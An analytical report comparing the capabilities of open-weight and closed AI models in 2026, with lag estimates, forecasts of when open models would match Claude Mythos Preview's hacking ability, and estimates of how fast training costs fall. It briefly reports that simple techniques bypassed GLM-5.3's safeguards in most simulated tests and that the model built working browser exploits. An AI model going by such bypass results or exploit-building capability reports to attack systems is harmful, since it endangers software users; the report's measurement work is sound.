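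Another commenter concluded instead from R1 that developers could cheaply add reasoning to an existing model. In one case this cost about $4,500, although that small model became good at little besides high-school mathematics. If the next advance is similar, keeping its details secret will again delay followers only briefly, but if it requires a huge new training run, they will need the money and chips as well as the idea.

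### Released models and internal ones

For models that people can use, Aschenbrenner's forecast was wrong. The two years he had in mind ended in mid-2026, and Raschka found that several leading open models had trailed by roughly two to six months at release, with no steady increase since 2024. The gap between countries didn't clearly widen either. The *State of AI Report* predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead on a major leaderboard, and it counted this as correct after Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place in the Arena's web-development ranking in July 2026. It added that the ranking covered one type of task and didn't show overall leadership.

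Aschenbrenner was right about several of the causes. Companies became more secretive, and reinforcement learning produced the next big advance. But he wrongly assumed that rivals would need the secret details. R1's developers needed a good base model, problems with checkable answers, and the knowledge that the approach worked. His forecast made an exception for leaks, but we can't apply it to o1 unless someone shows that DeepSeek obtained OpenAI's methods.

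The forecast may have done better for unreleased models. Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far stronger than anything they had released, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios story based on more than two dozen sources. A large internal lead is plausible because rivals can't distill a model they can't use, and they may not know which of its methods worked. But the story compares the two companies' internal models with public ones. Because Chinese companies also have unreleased models, this comparison doesn't show how far apart the companies are.

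Developers also held back earlier models. Open-weight models took 23 months to match GPT-4, counted from the end of its training. An open Chinese model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 within 64 days of its release. For the total lag to equal GPT-4's, Anthropic would have had to hold back the finished model for about 21 months. That seems unlikely, so the gap has probably narrowed even when counted from the end of training for models that are eventually released, though it may have widened for models that never are.

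Outside evaluators could help settle the question by running the same new tests on the best internal models of American and Chinese companies on the same day, and repeating this every few months. A gap that grew over several rounds would support Aschenbrenner, but a single large gap would not, because he predicted that the gap would widen. To test his claim of a 10- to 100-fold advantage, the companies would also have to disclose how much compute each model used. If a Chinese company reached the same score with a similar amount, American secrets could not be worth ten times as much compute.

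## How far behind are open-weight models in 2026, and why do the measurements differ?

According to Raschka, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. Other estimates from the same year range from about two to about seven months. Better data would settle only part of the disagreement, because people define the lag differently and test different skills.

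### From a score to a number of days

For each open model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag is the time from that day to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323. It was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, and 177 days behind on 3 December.

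The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Suppose a new best open model comes out every three months and is two months behind at release. The lag then climbs from two months to five, drops back to two, and averages three and a half, so a writer could truthfully report any of these numbers.

However, a new closed model does not immediately change the lag in days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's general index within a week of Kimi K3.1 Pro's release. Fable scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, 31 points above Kimi, but Kimi's lag was still measured from 1 September.

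GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was in a similar position. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60. A customer choosing between the two newest models would care about the nine-point gap, but a government that wants to know how soon people can download a given capability would care more about the 3.4-month lag.

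### A generous rule and a strict one

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, open models were an average of four months behind between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The gap in points also grew slightly, from about 7 to 8, but the 90% confidence interval for the newer figure is 7 to 11, so this growth may be noise.

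The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch AI resampled its data many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score in the original data, the average lag rose to six months.

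Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how much the rule matters. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6.

| Closed model for comparison | Score | Age when Kimi K2.6 came out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 8.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 2.4 months |

Raschka's rule compares Kimi with Gemini 3 Pro, the first of the three models to reach Kimi's level, which gives a lag of five months. Comparing Kimi with GPT-5, the last record-holder it beat, gives a lag of more than eight months. Opus 4.6 outscored Kimi by less than the uncertainty in Kimi's score, so a lenient enough rule could treat the two as equal and reduce the lag to less than three months.

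### One model, five lags

The choice of test matters too. For example, several groups compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models soon after Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. They included the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published its results in July, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested only skills relevant to cyberattacks.

The comparisons in the table come from yaroslavvb's chart, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

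| Test | Closed model with similar results | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall capability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

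The two ends of AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore come from different kinds of test, not from a margin of error. For the lower figure, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. For the higher one, models attacked simulated computer networks without human help. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, AISI estimates. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

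AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had even more uneven results than GLM-5.2. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but did worse in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking.

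In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so it has probably narrowed since then. AISI warned against assuming that the narrowing would continue. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had observed, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps.

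None of these lag estimates accounts for price. A long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make almost twice as many attempts with the open model, which partly offsets its lag in capability.

### How the date changes the cyber lag

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag at the upper end of AISI's range. The figure comes from a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this version. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

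Part of the difference from AISI's results comes from the date of measurement. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Closed models had passed 160 in April, so GLM-5.3 was between four and five months behind when Z.ai released the weights. When Epoch AI published its figure in mid-October, the lag was about a month and a half longer. Measured on release day, GLM-5.3 did about as well as GLM-5.2 had done on short cyber tasks two months earlier.

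### Seventy-one days or sixteen months?

Raschka correctly counted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. It was also the first open-weight model with strong benchmark evidence of matching GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier.

Llama surpassed the original GPT-4 and matched GPT-4o, which was 71 days old. The 71 days are the age of Llama's level of capability when it was released, while the 16 months are how long people waited for a downloadable model as good as the original GPT-4.

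For any one open model, the wait for a fixed target is usually longer than the model's lag behind the frontier. An open model that reaches a new level also passes older closed models that no open model had matched before, and the wait to match those began earlier. Infrequent releases make the difference larger. If an open model appears only once a year, it may arrive two months behind the frontier and still end a wait of more than a year for an older model's capabilities.

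The wait is the right measure for someone who wants to know when a particular dangerous capability will be available to everyone. Quoting "two months behind" for this purpose, as people could have done with Llama, would have been badly misleading. Carlini claimed that open models consistently trailed by about 24 months, which was too high by either measure but closer to the wait.

### Do benchmarks belong to an era?

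Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reject measuring all models with one set of tests because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". People write a test to separate the models of the day, developers improve their scores until nearly all models do well, and interest in the test fades. A 2023 test therefore can't separate 2026 models, while a 2026 test is so hard for 2023 models that their order on it is mostly noise.

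The article, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, in which models use software tools to carry out long tasks. Each era has its own tests. For early scaling, Cloutier and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 on tests that included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. They ran most of the tests themselves, with each open model set up as users would have run it at the time.

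They found that the gap moves in cycles. One company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

This result is tentative. Three eras allow only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best open and closed models at a given time is subjective. For instance, starting the reasoning era with the full o1 instead of o1-preview would shorten the catch-up time by about three months.

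The finding is still compatible with Epoch AI's roughly steady lag of three to four months. Cloutier and colleagues measure the wait for a fixed target, the model that opened each era. Followers can reach that model sooner than before while the leader advances just as quickly. Because the lag rises and falls in cycles, an average over several years is a poor estimate of the lag at most moments. Open models are likely to be furthest behind just after a new kind of advance, when outsiders most want to know how long the lead will last.

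### Skills that an index leaves out

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder on improving public scores. And an index can't include closed models that companies haven't released.

Work outside the usual benchmarks supports the first concern. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well at clearly defined tasks like programming, but open models struggled even with those. The sample is small, and each model had only one attempt at each task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind in September on a test of visual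 reasoning about furniture assembly.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes similar unevenness. Kimi K3 almost equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8. But in professional knowledge work, which was scored through head-to-head comparisons, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Mozilla took most of these comparisons from the models' developers, who had an interest in the choice of tests.

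Kimi K3 was also weak at hacking. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on general capability, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks in joint tests by the American and British government institutes. A general index can therefore greatly understate the lag in the capability a government is most worried about.

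Unreleased models are harder to correct for. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so this rule would exclude the model, even though its hacking ability was the main reason people were interested in the lag in 2026.

Popularity is a poor substitute for these tests. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Many customers choose a model because it is cheap and good enough for a simple job, so open-weight models can be heavily used and still be far behind on hard jobs.

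### The forecast of a zero gap

In June 2026, a chart showing open models rapidly closing in on closed ones spread on Twitter. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the chart's trend. The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, doubted this result and repeated the analysis for 18 separate benchmarks from the same source. The average lag across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Most of the improvement came from programming, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag grew moderately.

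| Forecast for 3 December 2026 | Predicted lag | Actual lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through one index | 0 months | 3.1 months | 3.1 months too short |
| Flat average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months | 3.1 months | nearly 2 months too long |

The flat average was the better forecast, though the comparison is imperfect because the outcome is Raschka's figure from the Progress Index, which neither forecast used. A composite index can also give a different lag from the average of separate benchmarks. But the straight-line forecast is wrong on any reasonable index, because Fable 5.2 was well ahead of every open model on 3 December. Even on the day of Kimi's release, the lag was 64 days.

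Programming probably explains why the line was wrong. Open developers had cut a 15-month lag in programming by 13 months, which left only a month or two to cut. The combined lag could keep falling at the same rate only if they caught up just as fast in other subjects, where Dborin had found them falling further behind.

Similar forecasts are easy to make from newer data. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. This length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A 4.4-month lag therefore meant that closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on this forecast.

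### When would anyone be able to download a Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. Because the company expected other models to gain this ability, it gave trusted defenders access first, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Several people then forecast how long this head start would last.

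In April, the security specialist Alex Stamos said that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up, as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 5 May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said companies had six to 12 months before Chinese models equalled Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. In June, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, estimated that open models would match the Mythos class in four to eight months. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued for a shorter lag.

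These forecasts were all bolder than a simple extension of past trends. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. If open models had kept trailing that trend by four to seven months, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after April.

Anthropic announced a match much sooner, on 29 September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, which anyone could by then download under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. GLM-5.3 scored five points lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, which supports a slightly weaker conclusion.

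| Forecast | Implied date of a match | If GLM-5.3 counts as a match | If it falls just short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos: about six months from April | October 2026 | Slightly too late | Too early |
| Amodei: 6–12 months from May | November 2026 to May 2027 | Too late | Still open |
| Mollick: 4–8 months from June | October 2026 to February 2027 | Slightly too late | Still open |

Naam looks right if GLM-5.3 counts, because Z.ai released it less than three months after June. The table is based on the assumption that Mollick was counting four to eight months from the date of the forecast. If Mollick was counting from Mythos Preview's release instead, the range runs from August to December and includes GLM-5.3.

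Anthropic's staff could test both models directly, which few outsiders could do. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for stronger safeguards, and announcing that a dangerous rival has arrived helps with both. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, so their main concern was access to the model's capabilities, which matters even if GLM-5.3 doesn't exactly match Mythos.

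Epoch AI's experiment suggests that GLM-5.3 was good enough to be dangerous. Epoch gave it security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the unfixed browser, at about $1,000 each. The experiment doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos, because Mythos could also find unknown flaws, which is harder than starting from a published fix.

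If "Mythos class" meant general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better candidate than GLM-5.3. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 in early November, about five months after Mollick's forecast and near the start of Amodei's range. Both forecasts would be successes if Fable 5.1 was at least as capable overall as Mythos Preview.

On the evidence so far, open models came close to Mythos in hacking within about five months. Stamos's forecast of six months was good on either reading, and the second half of Amodei's range looks too long. The trend-based estimate of 11 to 14 months was the least accurate. It was based on the assumption that followers would take as long to match a sudden jump as leaders would have taken to make the same progress gradually, but followers knew from April that the jump was possible.

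### The lag between OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading closed developers are usually much closer to one another. On 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released six weeks before Argon became public. Google's lag shrinks to about four weeks if Argon's limited release to partners is used instead.

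Even a leading company can fall further behind between major releases. In early September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157, roughly what the best models had scored in the spring. Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper models, so this gap overstates how far behind Google's research was, but its customers had to wait until October for a model near the frontier.

Two results from late 2026 allow a comparison of unreleased models. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI. Anthropic also posted a refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on 16 October, without human input. If that date is right, Anthropic's model found the algorithm before OpenAI's announcement showed that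 a refutation was possible.

Then, in early December, the two companies announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses or which company found them first.

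These coincidences suggest that the two companies' internal models are weeks apart on some very hard problems, but they don't measure the lag precisely. A company may hold a finished result until a rival publishes, which makes the public dates closer than the discoveries. People also notice when two companies solve the same problem and pay less attention to problems that only one has solved. The dates can also overstate the lag, since a company may have been able to solve a problem months before it tried.

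When OpenAI and Anthropic make the same discovery within weeks of each other, that limits what either can achieve by withholding it alone. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders several months before a comparable model was available for download. A similar delay for the cryptographic weaknesses depended on both companies keeping their methods secret.

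## Why does it get cheaper to match a fixed capability, and how predictable is the fall?

Once one developer has reached a level of capability, the cost of reaching it again starts to fall. If it falls at a steady rate, a forecaster can describe the decline with one number, the halving time *h*:

cost(*t*) = cost(0) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the time since the first developer reached the capability. If two costs are known, the halving time *h* is *t* divided by the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Cottier's central estimates for the cost of the final training run were $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for its copy, OPT-175B, which came about 24 months later. The ratio is 7.06 and its logarithm is 2.82, so the halving time is about 8.5 months, which means the cost falls about 2.7-fold each year.

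On this curve, a GPT-3 equivalent would cost about $960,000 by the end of 2022. Pilz and colleagues report that the company Mosaic claimed that year to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of its original cost, which Pilz and colleagues put at $4.6 million or more. That implies a cost of about $460,000, less than half the curve's figure. Meta's LLaMA-13B, which beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks in February 2023, would have cost between $215,000 and $710,000 at the chip prices Cottier used, compared with $810,000 on the curve. The extrapolation was too high both times, but by a factor of four at most.

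The halving time is much less certain than "8.5 months" suggests. A fall from $4.6 million to $1.7 million in two years implies a halving time of about 17 months, while a fall from $12 million to Mosaic's $460,000 by late 2022 implies six or seven months. Mosaic sold training services, so it had a reason to quote a low price.

### Some savings can happen only once

Followers save money in four ways, and only two of them can continue for long.

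Matching a fixed capability gets cheaper because computation gets cheaper and developers need less of it. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms and data also reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same capability. Neither trend has an obvious near-term limit.

Shared code and know-how help a team use more of its chips' peak speed. But Meta already reached 47% of that speed with OPT-175B, so later teams can only about double it. Followers also waste less compute on failed attempts. If a novice team's whole project takes five times the compute of its final run, copying settings that are known to work could save at most four-fifths of the total.

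The GPT-3 example relies heavily on a one-time saving. Faster chips and better use of them account for a factor of about 5.6 out of 7.06, which leaves very little for better algorithms. Extending the 8.5-month halving time into the future therefore assumes that algorithmic progress will replace the gains in chip use once they run out.

When two steady trends multiply, their halving rates add up:

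1/*h* = 1/*h*₁ + 1/*h*₂

If better chips halve the cost of matching a fixed capability every 24 months and better algorithms halve it every eight, together they halve it every six months, a fourfold fall each year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so that cost also halved about every six months.

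Followers also avoid paying for the research that produced the better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both findings can be true if most innovations are small. A follower who reads about a large one can use it without paying for experiments it could not have afforded.

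### How fast do algorithms improve?

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) established the usual way to measure how much less compute a fixed capability needs over time, which is to choose a level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. The measurement can't begin until somebody has reached the chosen level, so it leaves out the progress that made the capability possible.

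For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's size, training data, date and perplexity on standard texts. They then fitted a version of the loss formula in which the passing of time has the same effect as a bigger model and more data:

*L* = (*A*/*N*^*α*) × e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*^*β*) × e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

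*N* is again the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *Y* is the year, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* measure how fast algorithms improve. The number of weights needed halves every (*α*/*a*) × ln 2 years and the number of tokens every (*β*/*b*) × ln 2 years. Adding the two rates gives a halving time for compute of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This interval corresponds to a threefold to 28-fold fall in the compute needed over two years.

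Even that range may be too narrow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho criticised the 2024 model for assuming that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower.

Most newer estimates suggest the opposite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place them on one capability scale. Its main method implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, and two alternative methods give tenfold and twentyfold.

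*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the yearly fall in the training compute followers need to match a given capability. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Followers may improve faster than the frontier because they can distil the leader's model and already know the goal is achievable.

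The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, though the highest figure was based on less than seven months of data. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high average on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. The critic withdrew the point after removing both models lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic also objected that developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and that objection still stands.

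DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, after training that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The critic also predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 3 × 10^23 training operations, a 13-fold reduction, and gave an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The deadline has passed, but the forecast can't be checked against today's index because Artificial Analysis has changed the scale. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored only 51 on the new scale in June 2026.

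Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed to match a fixed capability falls tenfold each year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho found this figure suspicious too, because it would mean DeepSeek-V3 used its compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, although the two designs are not very different.

### Gains that small developers don't get

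The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains came from by training small models with and without the period's main innovations and measuring how much compute each one saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total was below 100.

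They found most of the missing gains by comparing models of different sizes. Before 2017, the leading language models used a design called the LSTM. Developers then switched to the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and all its successors. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute. In the experiments, it was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level. It reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023. Better balancing of model size and data multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

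The extrapolation runs from the largest LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 operations, to 2023 budgets of around 10^22, so a small error in the measured trend would change the result a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were working on large runs. If compute were scarce, they might get better at small runs.

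Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade for models trained with 10^16 operations, such as those a student or small laboratory might train. That is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give for hardware. A company trying to match GPT-3 benefits more, because most of the algorithmic gains are available at the scale it needs.

But GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so nobody trying to match it could repeat the biggest gain in the historical record, which came from switching to that architecture. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters. A series of ever-larger modern models seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who applies the eight-month halving time to GPT-3 or GPT-4 is therefore partly counting a saving that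 the original developer had already made.

Better data can still help these followers. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, J. Han, tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, which the two Brown graduates had built to copy GPT-2. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

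Changing both together saved only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, compared with the 44-fold that multiplying their separate savings would give. The models were tiny and the tests were easy. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also left out synthetic data and distillation, which followers use heavily.

The table puts these estimates side by side. They cover different periods and stages of training, which explains part of the disagreement.

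| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, main method | 6-fold | 5 months |
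| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 4 months |
| MIRI | Followers, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, which makes cost forecasts very uncertain. If a training run costs $100 million today, Ho's 80% interval implies that matching it in two years could cost between $40,000 and $25 million, ignoring cheaper chips. Forecasters can safely predict that the cost will fall, but they can't yet say whether it will fall far enough for a hobbyist to afford or only a start-up.

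### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

Prices for using models are public, which makes them convenient evidence of how fast costs fall. *The Price of Progress*, first published in November 2025, combined the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 with the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, it found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, halving about every two and a half months. The price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold a year, halving about every 16 months.

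Even for one benchmark, no single halving time describes the fall in price. A plausible reason is that the first model to reach a high score is large, expensive and without competitors, so its price has plenty of room to fall. Models with low scores had already been through these early cuts. A forecaster who measures the rate of decline just after a breakthrough and extends it for several years will probably predict prices that are much too low.

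The price of matching GPT-3.5's score on the MMLU exam fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year, according to the AI Index, an annual report quoted in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026).

These figures measure the price of using a finished model, not the one-time cost of training it. That price includes a profit margin, which competition can reduce without any technical progress. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove this effect by studying open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer. The price of a given score on these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the gains from cheaper hardware leaves a roughly threefold yearly fall from better algorithms. This result depends on counting only models that beat earlier ones on price or score. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score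 fell 1.2-fold a year, and the confidence interval includes the possibility of no fall.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training. The re-fitted version of DeepMind's formula implies that training a GPT-3 equivalent takes the least compute with 41 billion weights and 780 billion tokens. A model with 20 billion weights could reach the same loss with 2.1 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much. Someone who inferred training costs from prices would wrongly conclude that training had become cheaper.

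*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates of the halving time: eight months from the 2024 paper, six months from Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual fall, and seven and a half months from *The Price of Progress*. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the first estimate comes from pre-training and the last from prices for using models.

### When does the leader stay ahead?

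Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of who benefits when training gets cheaper. An actor invests *i* dollars. The price-performance of hardware, *f*ₕ, turns the money into operations, and the efficiency of algorithms, *f*ₐ, turns the operations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so a fixed *p* takes less investment (the access effect) and a fixed investment buys a higher *p* (the performance effect).

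The model has three kinds of actor. Large investors push the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller companies spend substantial sums without trying to lead, and individuals and academics can afford very little. At first, nobody can build an AI model with a given capability. As efficiency improves, the large investors can build one first, then the secondary actors, and finally individuals and academics. By then the large investors have more capable models. This result assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors have only the models they train themselves.

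Under these assumptions, the follower's lag is easy to calculate. If the leader spends *S* times as much as the follower and the cost of a fixed capability falls *F*-fold a year, the lag in years is

log *S* ÷ log *F*

A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 20 months behind if costs fall fourfold a year and 12 months behind if they fall tenfold.

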